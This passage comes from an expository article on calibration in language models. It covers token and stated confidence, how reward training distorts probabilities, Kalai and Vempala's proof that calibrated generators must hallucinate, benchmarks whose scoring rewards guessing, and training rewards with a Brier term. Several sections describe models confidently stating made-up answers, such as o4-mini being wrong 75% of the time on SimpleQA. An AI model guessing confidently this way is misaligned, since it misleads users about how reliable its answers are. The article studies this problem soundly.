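| Post-trained | Step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

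Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. The wording made little difference, which fits the idea that the group of replies matters, not the particular phrase. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size. The two studies measured different quantities. Choosing a letter also requires a model to connect each letter with its option, and small models may be bad at that.

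Calibrated small models still get far more questions wrong. Their answers are more scattered, so their confidence is lower too.

The researchers also tested whether a model must be able to predict its own answers to be well calibrated. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to produce the same mix of final answers as the original model, directly from a GSM8K question. The worse the add-on did, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could warn of miscalibration on ungraded questions. But there were only 15 combinations of model size and answering style, and most of those with large errors used step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation may partly reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

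### What rewards do to the probabilities

Post-training with rewards breaks the first link, because log loss is no longer the quantity that training minimizes. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose there are two possible answers to each of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and the first is right on 60% of them. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the earlier model. The best probabilities under this objective are proportional to

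$$p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$. If the old probability was a calibrated 60% and $\beta$ is 1/3, the new one is 73%. With a weaker penalty of 0.1 it is 92%, and with no penalty it is 100%, but the first answer is still right on only 60% of the questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant's token probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but that applying a single temperature of 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on three tests. The simplified case suggests why this could work. The table uses $\beta = 1/3$, chosen to suit that temperature.

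| Share of questions the answer gets right | Probability after reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

Reward training has pushed the probabilities towards 100% but kept their order, so adjusting a single temperature can correct most of the distortion. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct. This happens in the example without a penalty, where every answer gets 100%, so the 60% questions can't be distinguished from the 90% ones.

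Many developers train on pairs of better and worse replies instead of computing a reward. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, training tends to give it much more than 70% of the pair's combined probability. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong.

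Imitation training, by contrast, uses log loss, so by the same argument a model can stay calibrated through it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B. The base version and the version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than the version also trained on preference pairs, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison isolates the effect of the training stage better than a comparison of models from different developers would, but it covers only one model family.

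In the abstract of their November 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is broader than their theory. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but it doesn't rule it out. At least one post-trained model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was roughly calibrated by answer frequency in Wei and colleagues' test.

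The chat format may also worsen calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. A base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from anyone else's, but a chat transcript labels each turn with its speaker.

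### What step-by-step reasoning does

Long reasoning also undermines the argument for calibration, in a different way. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers the model couldn't have given immediately, so a model usually can't predict its final answer before it starts a long calculation. This means it can't tell whether it is facing a 70% question or a 95% question, and the adjustment that would fix its calibration isn't easy to learn.

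The resulting error can be underconfidence, as it was for base models that reasoned on GSM8K. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem end in 42 and the rest are spread over a dozen different wrong answers. The answer probability of 42 is 50%, but 42 is almost certainly right, because mistaken calculations rarely reach the same answer. On GSM8K the most common answer was nearly always correct, even when it had only a small lead. A user would therefore do very well by choosing the most common answer, but its share of the attempts would understate its chance of being right.

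The same base models were calibrated on the same math problems when they had to answer immediately, so math itself isn't the cause of the miscalibration. Immediate answers are, however, wrong more often on problems that need several steps.

### Failure or a different task

Wagner and Abend's charge of a category error implies that the overconfidence of post-trained models is not a calibration failure. In their example, two models are asked when a certain Mark Bils was born. One replies "March 22, 1958", and the other replies that it thinks this is the date but isn't sure. If both aim for accuracy and know of no better date, both should give that date every time. Their difference in confidence should appear in the wording, but it need not affect the probability of generating the reply. On this view, the common finding that generation probabilities exceed accuracy supports their account.

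They are right about the incentive. As with the 60% coin, if one of two answers has a 60% chance of being correct, a model that always gives that answer is right 60% of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be correct is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time.

But a developer could get the higher accuracy without losing the calibrated probabilities. Wagner and Abend describe a predictor as a learned distribution with a decision rule on top. A program can leave the model's probabilities at 60% and 40% and apply the rule "give the more likely answer" only when it writes the reply. This is easy when the answer is one letter. For longer replies, the program would have to compare groups of replies rather than individual tokens, so it is convenient to train the model to concentrate its probability instead.

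They suggest that phrasing a prompt as a question turns the model's task into prediction, for which concentrating on one answer may be best. But the question format alone can't explain why base models and their post-trained versions differ in calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues gave both kinds of model questions with solved examples. The base models stayed calibrated, while the post-trained versions, which also received instructions about the format, were often overconfident.

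We can reconcile this using Wagner and Abend's own distinction between writers who know an outcome and writers who must guess it. People who write quiz answers have usually looked them up, so a base model that continues a quiz imitates records of facts rather than guesses.

Both sides agree that users shouldn't read a post-trained model's token probability as its chance of being right. They disagree about whether developers should repair that probability or have the model state a different one.

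### Attempts at repair

Temperature scaling, which requires access to the token probabilities and a set of graded questions, is the standard method that others have to beat.

Xiao and colleagues instead continued training the post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from one field, such as medicine, using log loss on the correct letter. Their methods reduced calibration error from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, depending on the model and its earlier training. This in effect brings back log loss, the proper scoring rule that reward training had replaced, and applies it to an answer key.

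They found that too much of this training made models more accurate but overconfident again. To limit the overconfidence, they grouped the questions by the model's confidence, calculated the accuracy in each group, and added a penalty that pulled the model's confidence towards that accuracy. They interpret the trade-off as a boundary in accuracy, below which a model can be perfectly calibrated without becoming less accurate and above which perfect calibration is impossible.

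That boundary is best understood as a limit on what their fine-tuned models can reach, because recalibration can still correct the confidence without changing any answers. With four options, this works whenever the accuracy in a group is above 25%.

Other methods try to avoid graded answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base version of a model to calibrate its post-trained version, with pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This is attractive because the base model is often already calibrated. It is difficult when the two versions give different answers, because the base model's confidence in its own answer isn't the chance that the other answer is right.

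*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats models' bias towards their own answers as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a correction that needs no further training. If a model's confidence in the same answer changes depending only on who wrote it, some of the error comes from the conversation around the answer and may be easy to remove.

Reasoning needs a separate fix, because the appropriate level of confidence may change after a calculation. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give their confidence both before and after reasoning. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on math problems and tested on science and factual questions it hadn't trained on, where it had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of the methods compared. Some other methods were occasionally slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones but had larger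 calibration errors. Even the best results on the new subjects deviated from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, much as the trivia-trained probe had failed on other tasks in 2022.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem in the marble experiments, where models were given the odds but didn't reproduce them. It fine-tunes 12 models to match specified probability distributions and tests them on 12 families of distributions that weren't in the training. Success would make a model a better random number generator, but it wouldn't show that the model's confidence in a birth date is calibrated, because the prompt doesn't give the odds for a birth date.

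### What an answer key can show about truth

Base models learned only from text, yet on factual questions their answer probabilities matched how often the answers were right. This contradicts the claim that nothing ties a language model's probabilities to truth. TriviaQA has been public for years, so some of its questions may have been in the training text. Memorization would explain correct answers given with nearly 100% confidence, but not why answers a model gives half the time are right about half the time.

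However, the proof connects calibration to truth only through the reference answers, and it does not require those answers to be true. If a model were trained on quizzes whose answer keys contained popular misconceptions, the same argument would predict calibration about which misconception the key contains. The function $B$ can also be almost anything. It could group replies by length or language, and a base model that could predict those properties of its own replies should be calibrated about them too. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore describe this kind of calibration as a measure of how closely a model's distribution matches that of its training text.

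They expect an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, because its correct answers differ from what usually follows such questions in ordinary text. They didn't test this, but Kadavath and colleagues did, and their largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA. However, their prompt listed the possible answers, so the model only had to give the accurate statement more probability than the familiar mistake. On an open question, it would have to produce an answer that most people who write about the subject don't give.

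## Why a calibrated text generator states falsehoods

A base model can be perfectly calibrated on quiz questions and still get most of them wrong. If the answers it gives with 30% probability are right 30% of the time, 70% of them are false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated model must hallucinate about certain kinds of fact, at a rate one can estimate by counting facts in the training text.

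### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, and the theorem covers only arbitrary facts. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because anyone who knows the rule for comparing numbers can work it out without having seen it before. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule leads to this fact, so someone who hasn't read about the lunch can't distinguish it from the many false reports that sound just as plausible. Birth dates are also arbitrary.

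The conditions are deliberately favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the world doesn't change, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. Errors in the training text therefore can't explain the false statements that still appear.

Calibration has a special meaning here. It compares how often the model generates a claim with how often the claim appears in the kind of text the model learned from. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates claim $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the claim's frequency in the text. The model is calibrated if

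$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\,[\,p(y) \mid g(y) = z\,] = z$$

for every probability $z$ that it uses. In words, the claims it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in the text. Different wordings of a claim count together, as they do for answer probability. Kalai and Vempala explain that calibration on single tokens would mean little, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense and mostly wrote gibberish.

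Their definition is still easy to satisfy. A model that generates every possible claim equally often meets it, just as a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated.

### Facts that occur once

The theorem depends on how often new text will state a fact that the training text doesn't contain. Nobody can count the missing facts, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their total frequency, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once.

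If you remove a random statement from the training text, the chance that its fact is missing from the rest equals the share of statements whose fact appears only once. That share is also roughly the chance that a statement in tomorrow's newspaper gives a fact missing from the training text, because the newspaper statement has only one more statement to match than the removed one did.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birth dates, eight for each of 100 famous people and one for each of 200 obscure people. Dates stated only once account for 200 of the 1,000 statements, or 20%, so about 20% of future statements of birth dates should concern people whose dates are missing from the training text.

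The estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people, so it is 20% even though two thirds of the people in this example appear only once. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and Kalai and colleagues later call a closely related quantity the singleton rate.

### A lower limit on false statements

A calibrated generator trained on this text must give unseen claims a total probability of at least about 20%, because that is how often the text contains new facts. The text doesn't show which unseen claims are true. If a person's birthday is missing from it, only one of 365 possible dates is right. If the generator writes 1,000 statements about birthdays, about 200 will concern birthdays missing from the text, and on average fewer than one of those will be correct.

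In symbols, the probability $g(H)$ that the model generates a false claim satisfies

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, $n$ is the number of training documents, and $e^{-s}$ is the largest possible ratio of true claims to false ones. The miscalibration $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ is found by grouping claims with similar generation probabilities and averaging their text frequencies within each group. It is the largest difference between the total probability that the model gives to any set of claims and the total that these averages give to the same set.

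The last two terms are often small. With 100 million documents and 99% certainty, the square root is about 0.0006. If there are a million false reports of a lunch for every true one, the other term is 0.0003. But birth dates have only 364 false versions for each true one, which makes that term about 0.82. The bound then falls below zero and gives no information about birthdays. The 2025 version corrects this.

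The theorem also assumes that, after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the text. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could make fewer errors by learning their habits. *Innovation* (2026) examines a weaker version of the theorem without the assumption about frequencies. Its bound is vacuous once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen claims divided by the number of facts, which is about 365 for birth dates.

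A model can stay below the bound by being miscalibrated. If it repeats only birthdays it has seen, it makes no false statements, but it gives zero probability to facts that make up 20% of the text. Its miscalibration is then at least about 0.2, which reduces the bound to zero.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum rate of false claims could not be much higher and still hold for every calibrated model. They describe a program that picks a random fact from the training text 80% of the time and a random unseen claim the other 20%. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its claims are false. It would be a poor language model, since it would mention Einstein's birthday no more often than the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary.

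### A forecast of 20% and a claim made one time in five

The theorem sounds paradoxical because calibration is usually a virtue, but a forecaster reports its probabilities and a text generator doesn't. Suppose the evidence narrows somebody's birth date to five equally likely days. A forecaster gives each day a 20% chance, so the reader learns that the date is uncertain. A text generator with the same probabilities picks one of the five days and states it as fact.

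Over 1,000 such questions, the generator's dates are right about 200 times. The generator gave each date a probability of 20%, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though about 800 of its statements are false. The forecaster's probabilities are no better than the generator's, but the forecaster publishes them. The generator's probabilities determine how often it makes each claim, and the reader sees the claim without its probability. Asking the same question several times would reveal some of the uncertainty, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

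Kalai and Vempala describe this as a conflict between predicting text and producing it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even if the user meant "salad". A program that uses the same probabilities to report what somebody ate for lunch will usually write something false.

### Judging whether a statement is valid

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in September 2025 to errors of other kinds. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If the model misjudges a share $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$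 of the items, the share of false statements it generates satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold as the difference between how often the model generates statements above it and how often the training distribution contains them.

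In the proof, the model can misjudge an item by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Accepting an error means giving it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so a model that accepts a tenth of all errors generates false statements at least a tenth of the time. If the model instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the text, calibration requires it to generate statements with probability at or below $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ about a tenth of the time. Each valid statement in that group has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the group's probability, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

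This requires much less than full calibration, since only one threshold matters. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue along the same lines.

For arbitrary facts, they allow prompts and the reply "I don't know". With $N$ training examples and at least 99% certainty, the limit becomes

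$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \frac{2}{m} ,$$

where $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated model gives false dates at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed rate is below 8%. The familiar statement that 20% of single-occurrence facts means 20% hallucinations is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

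The comparison with judging validity also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether to end "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", at least half its endings will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. More training text of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped DeepSeek-V3.

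### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers compare their models on tests that reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine used this scoring. The other used a scale from 1 to 10, where "I don't know" could earn some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing a false statement.

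Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ expects

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $c$ exceeds $t$.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
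|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The September 2025 preprint lists the penalty for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, the rule Ghosh and colleagues used when they let small models answer or pass.

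Many earlier tests penalized wrong answers without telling the model, so a cautious model would do well on one test and badly on another, depending on the penalty. When the question states the threshold $t$, the best policy on every test is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above $t$. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it by repeating the questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

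However, the scoring rule can't give a model resolution. If a model is right on 60% of questions and can't tell which ones, its best policy at a threshold of 0.75 is to answer none of them. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* quotes the company's Kate Soule, who points out that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful either.

### Evidence and replies

The theorem is hard to test directly on a commercial model, because outsiders can't count the facts in its training text, and grouping all the wordings of each claim may be impossible in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations showed that changing the novelty of the training set changed the rate of false statements as Kalai and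 Vempala had predicted. But Miao and Kearns found no fixed formula for the size of the effect, because when they treated the bound as an equation, the weights on the monofact rate and on miscalibration varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data. These results support the mechanism, but they don't justify using a monofact rate to predict a particular model's error rate.

Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues introduced, give some support to the argument about grading. IBM reports that OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate on it than a small GPT-5 model, but guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. At most 25% of its answers were right, so if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would average −0.5 or worse, while a program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero. The comparison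 shows that a model can seem more accurate while making many more false statements. It doesn't show that grading caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways.

A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the instructions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of the argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The code for its experiments puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain. This design can show whether models respond to an incentive stated in the prompt, but not how much past tests influenced their training.

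Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it knows and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of text. Some commentators have nevertheless read the 2025 paper as a proof that hallucinations are unavoidable. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, writes that they are inherent in the statistical architecture of language models and that a larger training corpus can't eliminate them.

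Storchan's point about larger corpora is partly right. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, the fraction of distinct items that occur only once stays constant as the collection grows. But the bound depends on the share of all statements that occur only once, and that share can still fall as more of the text repeats familiar facts.

Pretraining produces guesses because the model has to divide all of its probability among possible continuations, and most documents that begin to state a birthday go on to give one. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares language models to pupils who guess on tests, and argues that training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. That describes ordinary test grading well but not pretraining, because log loss penalizes a model for putting probability on the wrong text, which leaves less for the right text.

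A developer could try to change this by penalizing "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining, but Santosh Vempala told IBM that this might have other bad effects.

### Choosing the best answer or none

Wagner and Abend deny that a model answering questions should be calibrated to its training text, because matching the text's frequencies makes its answers less accurate. Kalai and Vempala don't disagree, since they prove only that if a model is calibrated in this sense, it must hallucinate. They suggest that good predictors of text may need post-training for this reason.

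Always choosing the most likely answer reduces errors when the model has partial knowledge. It doesn't help with the five equally likely birth dates, where any choice is wrong 80% of the time, or with an unknown birthday, where any choice is wrong 364 times in 365. For arbitrary facts the model has never seen, choosing the best guess instead of a random one barely changes the error rate.

Abstaining reduces hallucination. In Kalai and colleagues' setting, suppose people reply "I don't know" to 5% of questions about birthdays. For a person not seen in training, a calibrated model then assigns a probability of about 0.26% to each date and 5% to "I don't know". If it samples its replies at random, 95% of them contain a date, and nearly all of those are false. If it always gives the most likely reply, it answers "I don't know" every time. Wagner and Abend's policy can therefore prevent hallucinations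 if the model has learned to admit ignorance, but web pages that mention a birthday seldom contain examples of people doing so.

A model that always abstains on unseen birthdays is miscalibrated in Kalai and colleagues' sense, because it answers "I don't know" far more often than people do. Its stated confidence in the dates it gives can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

A model can also hedge by writing "sometime in autumn" instead of a date, or by giving a probability, as Wagner and Abend recommend. A reply that gives 3 July a one-in-365 chance contains no false claim, although Kalai and colleagues consider such sentences unnatural. The theorem allows these replies because it bounds only how often a model that matches its training text makes specific false claims.

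### What follows for assistants

The bound gives no minimum rate of false statements for an assistant that post-training has made miscalibrated. Both papers reprint the plots from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that show calibration getting worse after post-training. Kalai and Vempala present them as an example of accepting worse calibration to reduce hallucinations. The plots are weak evidence for this tradeoff because they show the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, not of generated claims.

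A rate calculated from the training text also does not apply to users' questions. In the birthday example, only 20% of the statements concern unseen people. If half of the users' questions concern such people, and the assistant always gives a date, about half of its answers will be false even if it has memorized every date in its training text.

The theorem also can't explain every false statement about a specific person. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Academic works usually appear in several places, such as catalogs and their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent them. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store much more than titles.

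For facts like these, a better model or a database that the model searches while writing could remove many errors. A search can also find a birthday missing from the training text. But when the search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the assistant for making up a date.

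## Stated confidence and training scored against the truth

An assistant that makes up a birth date can still warn the reader by adding "about 20% sure". That percentage is a claim about how likely the date is to be correct, whereas a token probability describes what the model is likely to write next. Anyone who looks up the date can score the claim without access to the model's internals.

If a model is 95% likely to write "20%" as its confidence in a date, its stated confidence is 20%, not 95%. Wagner and Abend base their case for written probabilities on this difference.

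It still matters which event a stated confidence refers to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one particular reply from the model's expected accuracy on the question. Suppose a model gets a long calculation right in 40% of its attempts. Before it starts, the right confidence is 40%, which is also the number someone needs when choosing which model to send the question to. If the model then finds a result and confirms it by substituting it back into the equation, 95% may be right for that reply. Someone reading the reply needs this second number, even though the model's accuracy over many attempts is still 40%.

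### Measurements on questions with known answers

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its actual accuracy as the target. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two later findings. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that assistants trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high. Stated confidence could be too high and still be better calibrated than the token probabilities, because reward training had damaged the calibration of the token probabilities so badly.

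More recent models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law-school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them.

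Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and part of it is an artifact. Someone who states 75% confidence on every question will be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones, like the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain in both summer and winter.

Michael and colleagues therefore built a test in which the difficulty is visible in the question. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the comparison doesn't depend on a small sample of outcomes. The average stated probability of being within one year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, the stated average was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

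The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the worst calibrated, had an average stated confidence of 79.8% when 53.0% was justified, and its confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. The reasoning models may have done better because they reasoned for longer, but they were also mostly newer and larger. The life tables may also have been in some models' training data.

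*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. Questions about physical situations, calculations, and questions asking for a particular word in a well-known book each made up a quarter of the test. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test.

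| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

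The last column follows from the published accuracies and Brier scores. The event is "my answer is correct", so the base rate is each model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, but Gemini got more answers right, which makes a low score easier to reach. Opus's percentages were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages scored no better than a single percentage used for every question would have.

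ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that two models beat the human tester, but their lead on the Brier score is 0.002, smaller than the variation between runs. The volunteer had the best calibration error and the best skill score. This is one person, and the accuracies published for the four types of question average 66%, not 70.5%, though the skill score would be about the same with either figure.

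The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25%, the correct figure for a random guess among four options, but were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were less plausible. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was overconfident on the other questions. Nearly all its stated percentages were either close to 25 or above 80, with little relation to whether the answer was right. It was among the newest models tested, so calibration doesn't necessarily improve with each release.

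Models' bias towards their own answers can also be large. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that it raised confidence by up to 26% in tests of six open models. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence improved calibration by up to 26%.

### Why a reward for correct answers isn't enough

Reasoning models learn mainly from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and its best answer is right on 60% of them. If it also states its confidence as a percentage, its expected reward is 0.60 whether it states 0%, 60% or 100%, because only the answer is scored against the truth.

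Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the reward. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a probability $q$. A program checks the answer against a key and records $c = 1$ if it is right and $c = 0$ if it is wrong. The reward is then

$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of similar questions correctly. If it states 60% confidence, its reward is $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$ for a right answer and $-0.36$ for a wrong one, which averages $0.6 \times 0.84 - 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.36$. If it states 100% confidence, its reward is $1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, which averages only $0.20$. Training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. You can't tell from a single question that 60% is correct, but over many similar questions, stating 60% earns more than stating any other number.

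| Reply | Expected reward for correctness alone | Expected reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier answer, "0%" | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Likelier answer, "60%" | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Likelier answer, "80%" | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Likelier answer, "100%" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Less likely answer, "40%" | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Answer certain to be wrong, "0%" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward. The model therefore has no incentive to give a worse answer in order to be better calibrated.

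The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the 60% answer would score −0.24 on average, while deliberate nonsense given with 0% confidence would score zero, the highest possible score. Keeping the correctness term but replacing the Brier penalty with log loss, which is also proper, brings the problem back. The expected reward for the 60% answer would be $0.60 - 0.673 = -0.073$, so nonsense would again score higher. This happens whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

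This reward never makes abstaining worthwhile, unlike grading with a stated threshold. A model asked for an unknown birthday gets the highest expected reward by naming a date and stating a probability of about 0.3%. Whether that answer is better than "I don't know" depends on whether the reader looks at the percentage.

### Experiments with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, which left many answers uncertain. They then tested the model on new questions of the same type and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

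| Training | Accuracy, same type | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

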